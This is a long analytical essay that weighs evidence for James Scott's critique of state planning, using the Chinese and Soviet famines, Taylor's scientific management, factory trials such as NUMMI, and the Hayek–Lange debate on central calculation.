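Suppose region A expects to harvest 200 units and owes 100, while region B expects 120 and owes 20. Each needs 90 to survive, so the plan leaves each a margin of 10. Then both harvests fall by 15 per cent.

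| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Kept if the quota stays fixed | 70 | 82 |
| Kept if the state takes the planned percentage instead | 85 | 85 |
| Needed | 90 | 90 |

Both regions go hungry, and A, which still grows far more food, goes hungrier. In general, if a region expects a harvest of *Y* and the plan leaves it *c*, its quota is *Y* − *c*. If the harvest falls short by a fraction *d*, the region keeps (1 − *d*)*Y* − (*Y* − *c*), or *c* − *dY*. The region bears the whole loss, *dY*, which grows with the expected harvest. Together A and B harvested 272 units and needed 180, so the state could have taken 92 without starving anyone, but it took 120.

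Meng and colleagues use a similar example in which each region needs 100 units of food, but a poor harvest leaves the richer region with 94 and the poorer one with 107. People in the richer region starve even though the total of 201 is just enough for both.

The Chinese government had reasons for fixing quotas in advance. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so quotas were based on figures two or more years old, and a committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions. The government also had good reason to distrust newer reports, because local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or over-reported them to win promotion. They had less reason to lie when quotas did not depend on their reports. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that no central office could gather scattered knowledge in time, but the Chinese leadership also chose to ignore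 some of the information it received. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine in July 1959, the leadership did not lower that autumn's quotas.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect by estimating what the government would have expected each province to produce and subtracting what the province actually produced. They found that death rates rose with this gap, and they attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) to the quota system. The range depends on how they reconstructed the official forecasts, which they based on output two years earlier and recent growth. The estimate also includes the effect of late relief, because a government that did not know where harvests had failed could not send grain back there.

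China's experience after the famine suggests that a fixed quota is deadly mainly when it leaves no slack. The government kept much the same system but took far less, about 10 per cent of output by 1965 compared with almost 30 per cent in 1960. Output per head later fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times, and no famine followed. In the formula, the government had raised *c*. The 1959 quotas had been fragile because they depended on an accurate forecast. The same would be true of any target that takes the whole expected surplus, whether in grain or in parcels per hour.

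### The war on sparrows

The quota system relied on wrong estimates of the grain supply, and in the same years another policy reduced that supply. In 1958 the government began a campaign against four pests: flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. Sparrows were included because farmers had complained to Mao that they ate grain, but they also feed their young on insects, including some that destroy crops. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered an outbreak of insects and had to import new birds. The campaign went ahead. People smashed nests and beat pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion, and they killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

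Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how the 1958 campaign against sparrows affected harvests. Nobody had counted sparrows in each county beforehand, so they used a standard ecological model. The model uses modern birdwatchers' records to estimate the range of climate, soil and altitude in which sparrows live, then scores each county by how well it fits that range. They compared harvests in high-scoring and low-scoring counties before and after 1958. The harvest figures come from county histories that local committees compiled in the 1990s, when nobody had a target to meet. The method assumes that harvests in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the campaign. Before 1958, they had not diverged in a way that would explain the later losses.

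After the killing began, a county whose score was one standard deviation higher lost an additional 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) Output of sweet potatoes, which are less exposed to locusts because they grow underground, rose in the same counties, though mostly after 1960, when the government let farmers plant them for themselves. Frank and colleagues calculate that the loss of sparrows accounts for about a fifth of the national fall in crop output during the famine.

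The quota system made the damage worse because officials expected more grain where there were fewer sparrows, and so raised quotas in the counties where harvests were falling. In 1960, a county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow score had 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, about a tenth of that year's average death rate. Over the whole famine, the effect adds up to nearly two million deaths, or 6.5 per cent of the toll.

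The estimate of deaths is less secure than the estimate of crop losses. When Frank and colleagues pool the years 1958 to 1961 and use the full range of scores, the estimated effect on deaths is smaller than its margin of error. The effect is clear for 1960 alone, and when they compare the upper half of counties with the lower half. The national totals also assume that a county with a score of zero lost nothing. Because the suitable counties are mostly in the north, another disaster that struck the north after 1958 could be mistaken for an effect of the missing birds. Frank and colleagues allow the east, middle and west of the country to change differently over time, but that would not fully remove a shock confined to the north.

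Even with these doubts, the study is some of the best evidence for Scott's claim that forcing reality to fit a simplified model destroys what kept it working. Officials treated the sparrow as a bird that eats grain, much as German foresters treated dead wood as waste. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests in March 1960, after scientists had sent him a report on what sparrows eat. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues had difficulty confirming the purchase.

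Mao's campaign against sparrows fits Scott's account of practical knowledge much less well. The farmers' complaint about the birds was misleading, and the scientists were right. Their evidence was ordinary techne, drawn from studies of birds' diets and the experience of other countries. Scott's high modernists put too much trust in experts, but Mao overruled his. The biologists could object but not stop him, which is closer to Scott's point about power without resistance.

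### Collective farms and the seizure of grain

Soviet collectivization is the deadliest scheme that Scott examines at length. From late 1929, Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their land, animals and tools and work together on large farms. Scott traces the idea partly to international enthusiasm for industrial farming. In the late 1920s, three American specialists spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a 500,000-acre Soviet wheat farm.

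Scott argues that the collective farms failed as agriculture, since yields of many crops stagnated for decades, but were more successful as a tool for seizing grain. Peasants had divided up the landlords' estates after 1917, and tax officials no longer knew who farmed what or how much a household could spare. Collectivization replaced millions of small holdings with large units that the state could supervise. The economic historian Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine* that one collective granary is easier to search than a hundred separate households. A scheme can therefore fail at its stated aims and still give its sponsors what they most wanted, a possibility that Seabright's two senses of failure leave out.

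The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed between 5 and 10.8 million people. Naumenko (2021), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, found that the weather of 1931 and 1932 should have given Ukraine a harvest close to its average for the late 1920s. Naumenko attributes up to 52 per cent of the excess deaths there to collectivization and at most 8.1 per cent to weather, which some historians blame for the famine. Among Ukrainian districts with similar soil, past output and weather, those with more households on collective farms lost more people.

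Collectivization could have raised deaths by reducing harvests, because peasants had no reason to produce a surplus that the state would take, or by enabling the state to take more grain. In her doctoral dissertation, *The 1933 Soviet Famine*, Naumenko (2018) concluded that lower production was responsible, although she described the evidence as indirect. If she was right, the ease of seizing grain explains less of the difference in deaths between districts than Scott's account would suggest. It could still have contributed to the famine as a whole, since the state took grain from every district.

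### Planning error or deliberate targeting

About 40 per cent of the Soviet dead were in Ukraine, which had about a fifth of the population. A planning error could have caused this without any hostility to Ukrainians, because they lived on some of the country's best grain land, where a fixed quota does most harm. In her dissertation, Naumenko found the same pattern in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine as in China, with more deaths in 1933 where the 1932 harvest had been larger. She attributed it to inflexible quotas.

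Comparing places that grew the same amount of grain but had different shares of Ukrainians can separate the two explanations. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) makes this comparison across 19 provinces in the same three republics. For equal harvests and urban populations, a wholly Ukrainian province would have had 51 more famine deaths per thousand people than a province with no Ukrainians, compared with a normal death rate of 21 per thousand. Once the calculation included the Ukrainian share, the size of the harvest no longer had a reliable effect.

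Markevich and colleagues tested this result in several ways:

- It held among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, and between districts of the same province.
- Other minorities, taken together, died at about the same rate as Russians.
- In the famine of 1892, under the tsars, provinces with more Ukrainians did not have more famine deaths, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or village life is an unlikely cause.

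They also found a policy that could have caused the difference. In 1932 the state's share of the harvest was about 18 percentage points larger in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one without Ukrainians. The state had already planned, in targets published in 1928, to leave Ukrainian areas with less grain than others for the same output.

The figures for Ukraine as a whole also do not fit well with a fixed quota. The harvest fell from 16.8 million tons in 1931 to 9.1 million in 1932, and the amount the state took fell from 7.3 million to 4.2 million, so its share went from about 43 per cent to 46 per cent. Stalin had lowered the original target, and officials could not find all the grain they wanted, but villagers were still left with about half as much as the year before. They kept about 0.5 kilograms per person per day and needed 0.78. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's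 own towns, everyone in the republic would have had 0.79. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves.

By the winter of 1932 the government could hardly be called blind, since news of starvation had reached Moscow after the previous harvest. In December the leadership ordered regional officials to crush "counter-revolutionaries" and nationalists, whom it accused of sabotaging grain collection, and in January it closed Ukraine's borders to peasants trying to leave. It also knew where Ukrainians lived, because the 1926 census had recorded everyone's ethnicity. Markevich and colleagues suggest that officials who could not tell which peasants were likely to resist may have used ethnicity as a crude marker. If so, legibility helped the state use a simplified category to decide whom to punish.

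Planning error and targeting may also have worked together. A government that suspects peasants of hiding grain will not lower its demands until it has checked their reports, and it will delay longest for the people it trusts least. Secret police records suggest that Ukrainian peasants resisted collectivization more strongly than other peasants, although the statistical evidence is only moderate. This complicates Scott's condition that society be too weak to resist, because Ukrainian peasants could alarm the government but not stop it, and they may have suffered more as a result. In China, planning error is the more natural explanation, because the famine struck the Communist Party's rural supporters and the home provinces of its leaders.

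### What the comparisons leave to judgment

Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. This is compatible with the estimate that collectivization explains up to 52 per cent of the deaths. The percentages are not shares of a total, because each estimates the effect of a separate hypothetical change. The same death can count towards both, since collectivization went further in Ukrainian districts.

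The comparison also relies on an inference, because nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity. The extra deaths in Ukrainian areas were very likely those of Ukrainians rather than their Russian or Jewish neighbours, since the Ukrainian share of the rural population fell after the famine and did not recover.

Establishing the motive requires documents and judgment. The government may have meant in 1928 to starve Ukrainians, but its plan targets assumed much larger harvests, which would have left them enough to eat. It may instead have planned to keep them poorer than others and then, when the harvest failed, chosen to let them die. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime culpable either way. *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, an earlier version of their study, described the evidence as consistent with an attempt to control grain production rather than to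 exterminate Ukrainians. Naumenko adds that statistics cannot show whether the bias came from Stalin or from local officials, and no one has found an order that would settle the question.

None of these studies can show that central planning makes famine more likely, because every province in them was under central planning. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies, naming China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. All three were also dictatorships, so the figure cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of dictatorship.

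## Factory records and management trials: Taylorism tested

Factories allow better comparisons than the famine provinces did, because many firms do similar work, some change their methods while others keep the old ones, and researchers have occasionally chosen at random which firms received help changing their methods. Factories also directly test Scott's argument, because Frederick Taylor openly set out to replace workers' practical knowledge with written rules.

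### Taylor's stopwatch

Taylor started as a day labourer at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 and soon became a gang boss. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he recalls that the machinists had agreed to hold output to about a third of a good day's work. They had good reason, because employers paid by the piece and cut the rate once men began to earn more. Taylor fined men for broken machines, lowered piece rates and trained newcomers to work faster. After about three years he had doubled the output of many machines. When friends in the shop asked whether they should produce more, he admitted that in their place he would resist too.

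Taylor blamed the conflict mainly on managers' ignorance of how long a job ought to take. He reckoned that the men he supervised had, between them, ten times his knowledge and skill. His remedy was time study. An observer splits a job into small movements, uses a stopwatch to time good workers doing each one, drops the movements that seem unnecessary, and adds up the remaining times, with an allowance for rest and delay. If the movements take 20 seconds and the allowance is 25 per cent, the standard time is 25 seconds, or 144 pieces an hour. Taylor believed that workers had perhaps forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing each task, and that one of these was always quicker and better than the others.

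Under Taylorism, managers had four duties. They gathered the workers' traditional knowledge and turned it into "rules, laws, and formulae", chose and trained a man for each job, made sure he followed the rules, and took over the planning. Each worker usually received written instructions at least a day ahead, giving the method and the exact time allowed. A man who finished correctly and on time earned 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wage.

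Scott quotes Taylor's passage about gathering knowledge in *Seeing Like a State* and treats Taylorism as high modernism in the factory. Taylor called traditional knowledge the principal asset of every tradesman, which is close to Scott's view of metis. But Taylor thought experts could extract the best of it and improve on it, and that the man best suited to a job was incapable of understanding the science behind it. Scott thinks some of the knowledge is lost in the transfer, and that managers want the transfer partly because it gives them control.

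### The pig-iron story

Taylor's favourite example came from the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where about 75 men were loading pig iron onto railway cars. Each man picked up a 92-pound bar, carried it up a plank and dropped it in the car. The men averaged 12.5 long tons (of 2,240 pounds) a day each, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. By his account, he and his assistants watched the gang for three or four days, investigated the four strongest candidates and chose one, whom he called Schmidt. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest. Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons by half past five and earned $1.85 instead of $1.15.

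The new task was about 1,156 bars a day, or one every 31 seconds for ten hours, up from about 300. Output per man rose by 280 per cent and pay by about 60 per cent, so the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. In a long footnote, Taylor answered people who doubted the tonnage by relying on a "law" that a labourer doing such work could be under load for only 42 per cent of the day.

*Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), by the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni, compares Taylor's account with a June 1899 report by two managers, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. The managers had asked ten strong men to load a car as fast as they could, and the men loaded 16.5 tons in 14 minutes. At that speed, each man would load about 71 tons in a ten-hour day. The managers rounded this up to 75, took off about 40 per cent for rest and delays, and set the task at 45 tons. They based the task on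 a 14-minute sprint, without any law of fatigue. The ten men refused to work on the new terms and lost their jobs. Schmidt was a labourer named Henry Noll, who did load about 45 tons on many days, but few others could keep up with him. The company had sold about 10,000 tons of iron, not the 80,000 Taylor reported.

American Heritage's *Vell den i vas high priced man* places Taylor's pig-iron story in "the folklore of scientific management". Wrege and Stotka (1978) showed in *Cooke Creates a Classic* that Taylor took much of the text of his book from an unpublished manuscript by his associate Morris Cooke. A *Letter to the Editor* on the book's origins adds that Cooke borrowed the pig-iron story from Taylor's talks and embellished it.

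Even if every figure were right, the story would be poor evidence for a science of loading. Taylor changed the pay, the choice of men, the supervision and the rest breaks at once, and any one of them could have raised output. Noll also carried the bars in much the same way as before. The episode shows that an unusually strong man will work much harder for 60 per cent more money.

### Watertown and Hoxie

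Taylor claimed in 1911 that 50,000 Americans worked under his system and that they had never gone on strike. That August, the moulders at Watertown Arsenal, an army gun-carriage factory in Massachusetts, walked out. According to Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action*, the strike began when a foundry worker refused to work against a stopwatch. The moulders went back after about a week, but they petitioned the government, calling the method humiliating and "un-American in principle".

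They seem to have objected more to the timing of men than to reorganisation itself. *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike, notes that army officers had already tried Taylor's methods in some government workshops and met hardly any resistance. Aitken faults Taylor's followers for naively ignoring the emotional side of work. A House committee questioned Taylor and in 1912 recommended no legislation, but from 1915 Congress used its army funding bills to ban stopwatches and bonus pay in the arsenals. The ban lasted until 1949.

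Scott's book lacks cases like Watertown, where the people affected could organise and appeal to elected representatives. They stopped the part of the scheme they hated most, as Scott would predict. The case is weaker evidence that their resistance prevented a disaster, because many private firms used stopwatches on workers who had no union and no committee to hear them, and those firms did not collapse.

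Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, gathered wider evidence at the time. The United States Commission on Industrial Relations, a federal inquiry into labour conflict, asked him to investigate scientific management with two advisers, one representing employers and the other unions. They visited 35 shops and consulting firms, nearly all of which Taylor and other leaders of the movement had recommended as the best examples. *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915) gives Hoxie's own views, and the Commission never approved it as its report.

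Hoxie accepted that the new methods could raise output and benefit workers, but he found no shop that followed Taylor's system fully. Few employers selected workers scientifically, and most trained them in only one narrow task. He called time study "the special sport of individual judgment and opinion". The observer chose which worker to time, how many readings to take, which movements to count as waste and how much rest to allow. In the earlier example, raising the rest allowance from 25 to 50 per cent would cut the standard from 144 pieces an hour to 120, and timing the work cannot show which allowance is right. Hoxie also worried that employers would collect the craft workers' knowledge and hand it back as instructions for small tasks, so that nobody on the shop floor would learn a whole trade.

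The movement's own leaders had picked the shops, which makes the finding stronger, since their best examples should have come closest to the theory. Historians later reached a similar conclusion from company records. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, found that real installations only superficially resembled Taylor's descriptions and mostly aimed to coordinate large factories by tracking materials, tools and orders. In *A Mental Revolution*, Nelson traces organised labour's hostility largely to firms that applied time study without the rest of the system. Much of the gain from scientific management may therefore have come from routine measures such as storerooms and schedules, and much of the conflict from time study. The comparison matters again now that software times workers, a practice many critics call digital Taylorism.

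### Working to rule at Caterpillar

Scott's examples of work-to-rule strikes include one at Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. Workers dropped the quicker methods they had devised on the job and went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, used resale prices to measure the damage from a labor dispute at Caterpillar. The company and the United Auto Workers had no contract from 1991 to 1998, and during that time the union made it official policy for members to follow orders precisely and take no initiative. Faults in a bulldozer may not appear for years, but they should lower its price when the owner sells it. Mas collected auction records for about 48,000 used machines sold between 1994 and 2002, and compared those Caterpillar made in the United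 States with those it made abroad, before, during and after the dispute.

American machines from the dispute years sold for about 5 per cent less than they otherwise would have, received worse appraisals and changed hands more often. The 5 per cent average probably understates the effect, because some of these machines came from plants without a union. Mas puts the total loss to the machines' users at $400 million or more. Workers could affect quality in many ways that an inspector would miss. An under-tightened bolt lets parts work loose, an over-tightened one can break, and badly applied paint lets in rust.

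This supports Scott's claim that written procedures leave out something that matters, but it does not show that what they leave out is knowledge. Workers who felt betrayed by the company may have taken less care. There were also two strikes during the dispute. During the second, from June 1994 to December 1995, Caterpillar ran its plants with office staff, new hires, temporary workers and the third of union members who crossed the picket lines, so beginners may have built some of the bad machines.

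Production also continued, whereas in the usual account of a work-to-rule it stops. Caterpillar's sales rose by 23 per cent in 1994 and 11 per cent in 1995. The union eventually signed almost the same contract it had refused, and Mas calculates that the company probably saved more on labour than it lost through poor quality. Customers who bought new machines before their faults were known bore part of the loss. The factory did depend on informal practice, but not enough to prevent the company from winning the dispute, and a firm may rationally decide to do without some of its workers' goodwill.

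### Random trials of better management

Historical cases like these mix changes in method with strikes and pay cuts. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the changes to firms at random. *Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) reports one such trial in large textile firms in India. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* lists a sample of 17 firms and dates of 2008 to 2011.

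Consultants spent a month in every plant, including the control plants, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. In the treated plants they stayed another four months to help carry out the changes. The recommendations included recording defects, machine breakdowns and stock, writing standard operating procedures, and holding daily meetings to act on the records. As J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* explains, firms had often not heard of the less common practices and did not think the common ones would be profitable.

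In the published results, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and that the treated firms opened more plants within three years. Innovation Growth Lab, which compiles trials of business support, lists the components:

| Outcome in treated plants | Change |
|---|---|
| Quality defects | Down by about a third |
| Inventory | Down by about a sixth |
| Output | Up 9.4 per cent |
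| Annual profit | Up about $325,000 |

The consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a charitable rate. At the market price of about $250,000, it would still have paid for itself within a year. The measured benefit may also be too low, because the control plants received the diagnosis and may have acted on some of it.

The results are awkward for anyone who takes Scott to mean that counting and standard procedures generally make things worse, because the plants did better once their owners had better information about them. Bloom and colleagues also found that owners then delegated more decisions, since they could check how a plant was doing without running it themselves. Taylor wanted managers to use their new knowledge to dictate each movement. The Indian owners had less need to dictate once they could see the results, although the power they gave up went to plant managers rather than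 weavers.

Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) covers a much longer period. In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for Italian managers to learn methods at American factories and offered Italian firms loans to buy modern American machines. Firms in five regions applied, but an unexpected budget cut then restricted the programme to one province in each. Giorcelli compared eligible firms in the chosen provinces with eligible firms that the cut excluded. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, and they had been developing similarly before the programme.

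Productivity at firms that sent managers abroad was about 15 per cent higher than at comparable firms after one year and nearly 50 per cent higher after fifteen. Firms that received only machines also improved, but their advantage faded within about a decade. Firms that did both gained more than the two separate gains combined. The managers' knowledge came from factories thousands of miles away and worked in places as different as Lombardy and Sicily, which counts strongly in favour of techne.

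Neither study tests Taylorism proper. The firms adopted packages of practices, including maintenance, stock control, planning and staff training, and the results do not isolate the effect of any single practice. A firm that had never recorded its defects could gain a great deal by starting to record them, without anyone timing a weaver's movements.

### Who may change the standard

A car plant in Fremont, California, comes closer to isolating what workers object to. General Motors closed it in 1982, after years of wildcat strikes and absenteeism of 20 per cent or more. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota. About 85 per cent of the new workforce had worked at the old plant, and they belonged to the same union.

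Paul Adler, a management professor who studied the plant, described the change in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). Toyota's system was more standardised than the one it replaced. Each job took about a minute, with every movement written down. Under General Motors, some eighty industrial engineers had set standards that workers ignored when nobody was looking. At NUMMI, workers in small teams timed one another with stopwatches, compared different ways of doing the job and wrote up the best one in detail. They then compared it with the method of the team on the other shift. Everybody followed the agreed version, but anyone could propose a better one, and a worker who saw a fault could pull a cord to stop the line.

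By the end of 1986, productivity was higher than at any other General Motors plant and about twice that of the old Fremont plant. Absenteeism fell to 3 or 4 per cent. In 1991 workers made more than 10,000 suggestions, and managers adopted over 80 per cent of them.

Adler concluded that standards alienate workers when engineers impose them, but can teach and motivate workers who write and revise the standards themselves. His account explains more than Taylor's or Scott's. A written procedure at NUMMI recorded what a team had learned, much as Squanto's advice about oak leaves let newcomers benefit from other people's experience. The procedure could improve because the people who knew where it failed had the right to change it.

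Other things changed at Fremont too. The company promised to avoid layoffs, and when sales fell in 1988 it put spare workers into training. The new hires had just spent two years without their old jobs, so they had reason to make the plant succeed. The work was also harder. Adler reports that workers were busy for about 45 seconds of each minute at the old plant and 57 at NUMMI. That alone would raise output by about a quarter, a good part of the improvement though not most of it. Some union critics called the system "management by stress". Although workers wrote their own standards, California's safety regulator cited the plant in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model. The company did better at its next changeover, after pressure from the union.

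An earlier experiment varied participation more directly. In the 1940s the psychologists Lester Coch and John French studied the Harwood pyjama factory in Virginia, where workers resented changes to their jobs. Managers told one group what its new method would be, while workers in other groups helped to design the method and set the rate. The first group's output fell and stayed low, and 17 per cent of its members quit within forty days. The groups that took part recovered within days and later exceeded their old output by about 14 per cent.

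The groups had only 7 to 18 people each and did different jobs. French and two colleagues repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory in 1960 and found no difference in output. They attributed this partly to Norwegian workers' view that such matters belonged to their union. Historians have pointed out that Harwood's managers were trying to keep a garment workers' union out at the time. Participation that managers can withdraw differs from a right that workers can enforce. NUMMI's workers had both, so it is impossible to tell from that plant which mattered more.

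### What a trial can miss

Scott's argument is largely about rare, severe failures, which trials can easily miss. The Indian experiment had 14 treated plants. Suppose that one plant in a hundred has a serious accident each year, and that a new method doubles the risk. The chance of at least one accident among the 14 plants in a year would rise from about 13 per cent to about 25 per cent. A trial of that size would therefore probably record the gain in productivity and no accident.

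Output records can also miss defects that become apparent only years later. Krueger and Mas, in *Strikes, scabs, and tread separations*, studied a Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, where a long strike and the use of replacement workers in the mid-1990s closely coincided with worse tyres. Defects were especially common around the time the company demanded concessions. Firestone recalled millions of tyres only in 2000, and American regulators eventually linked 271 deaths to tread separations, many of them in tyres from other plants. The cause at Decatur was a labour conflict rather than a new method of management, but a manager judging the plant by its output in 1995 would not have seen the problem.

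Trials are no better at detecting lost skill. An owner who planted spruce in 1850 would have reported excellent results for decades while the soil deteriorated. Productivity in Giorcelli's firms rose for fifteen years, which makes a similar decline there unlikely. When Bloom and three of his colleagues returned to the Indian plants in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices but still used more of them than the control plants did. However, both studies measured firms, and neither tested whether shop-floor workers could still do the work when the written procedure did not fit, which is where Hoxie had expected the loss of skill to appear.

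## Theory: what a central model leaves out, and whether machine learning changes that

If their assumptions hold, theoretical arguments can cover the rare disasters and slow losses of skill that management trials miss. The three that bear on Scott's claims concern knowledge the centre lacks, measures that become unreliable once pay depends on them, and faults that strike many places at once. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, may weaken some of these arguments and strengthen others.

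### Prices and the man on the spot

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate by arguing that a state which owns every mine, mill and machine has no market in them, and so no prices for them. A planner considering a railway can list the steel and labour it would use and the coal and labour it would later save, but without prices cannot tell whether the savings are worth the cost.

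Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, accepted in the 1930s Mises's point that planners needed prices, but thought they could set them. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price for each kind of steel or machine. Managers of state factories use whichever method is cheapest at those prices, and expand output until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. If steel runs short, the board raises its price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. The board therefore needs to see only shortages and surpluses.

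In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek shifted the dispute from calculation to knowledge. He argued that finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic if a single mind had all the facts, but nobody does. Experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, but much of what an economy uses is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers, and someone who knows that a machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

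Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot", who would learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing which happened.

This argument depends on conditions changing often. Hayek wrote that central planning would be much less formidable if detailed plans could stand for long periods. The argument also depends on prices reflecting what matters, which they don't when a factory pollutes a river for free, and on the person on the spot using their knowledge for a purpose that other people share.

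The last condition can decide whether head office should delegate. Suppose one depot needs 8 drivers today and another needs 12. Head office knows only that depots need 10 on average, so it sends 10 to each and is wrong by two both times. The depot managers know the right numbers but like some slack, so each would ask for one driver too many. If the loss from a mistake is the square of its size, the loss per depot is 4 under head office's rule and 1 if the managers decide. Head office should let the managers decide, unless it can learn to predict each depot's needs to within one driver.

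### Whether Scott restated Hayek

DeLong thought that Scott had arrived at Hayek's argument without admitting it. He found six references to Hayek in the index of *Seeing Like a State* and none to Mises, and he suspected that Scott kept his distance for fear of seeming to endorse free-market conservatism. DeLong also rejected Scott's claim that markets erase local practice as states do. He saw metis throughout modern capitalism, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a bar code. Firms that try to design such skill out of the work usually fail, he wrote, and competitors that value it take their place.

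Hayek's and Scott's arguments overlap, but they had somewhat different kinds of knowledge in mind. Hayek's shipper knows a fact that will be useless by next week, and he could telephone it to someone. Scott's metis is mostly skill, which can't be passed on that way. A sensor on the ship could report the shipper's fact, but it would not teach anyone to steer.

The political scientist Henry Farrell defended Scott on markets in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), arguing that states and markets standardise together because strangers who trade over long distances need common categories. Banks once relied on managers who knew their borrowers and now rely on credit scores. The change let many more people borrow but lost some of what the managers knew, and Farrell thought that trust in such numbers had contributed to that year's mortgage crash. He also attributed the cheap, delicious tomatoes of Florence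 to informal ties between small farms, carriers and shops, though he admitted that he could not prove this.

*Scott versus Hayek* (Farrell, 2010) uses the example of grain, taken from an interview with Scott. The large granaries of nineteenth-century Chicago sorted many varieties of crop into two or three grades so that merchants could ship them in bulk. The grades then influenced what farmers planted, and the surrounding region turned to single crops. Farrell concluded that global markets depend on standard categories, and that the price system systematically destroys tacit knowledge.

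Timothy Lee, a participant in the Cato symposium, objected in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010) that Farrell had built a straw man. Lee argued that Farrell had never asked what Hayek thought markets were better than, and had made Hayek a champion of large commodity markets over smaller ones that use more local knowledge. Farrell replied in *How Do You Like Those Tomatoes?* (2010) that Lee had misread him. Readers of Farrell's original post made what may be better objections. One thought traders would split a grade in two if enough buyers cared about the difference. Another, Tim Worstall, who had written a technical standard for the metals trade, thought a standard could be a way to record and spread local knowledge.

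"Destroys" is probably too strong. A grade discards information about a particular sack of wheat, but the farmer still has it. The skill disappears only if farmers stop growing the varieties that called for it, as some around Chicago apparently did. In a letter to Cato Unbound, the political theorist Jacob Levy distinguished the pressure a high land price puts on an owner to sell from the pressure the Union Army put on American Indians. *Markets and Metis* (2024) observes that the last section of Scott's book repeats the claim about markets but that its central chapters do not develop it.

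### What faster computers would change

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. The statistician Cosma Shalizi put a figure on it. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered linear programming, a technique that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. It finds the plan that gives the largest weighted total of outputs within fixed limits on resources. With the best methods known in 2012, the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

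(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* the number of limits and *ε* the error that the planners will accept. If *m* grows along with *n*, the steps grow as *n* to the power 3.5, and a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a plan with 12 million variables in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables and takes about a thousand years to compute. Accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one part in a million only halves the time.

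Lange's idea of calculating only the prices does not help either, since Shalizi knew of no easier way to find them than finding the whole plan. Planners could split the problem into pieces and ignore most of the connections between them, but Shalizi observes that each piece would then look very much like a firm.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several results described in Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier guarantees depended on the number of digits in the data, so longer numbers could mean more steps as well as slower ones. The number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

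The result settles a famous open question, but it does little for Lange's planning board. It removes the dependence on precision, which contributed least to Shalizi's estimate. His figure of a thousand years came from the exponent of 3.5, and a strongly polynomial algorithm can have an exponent that large or larger.

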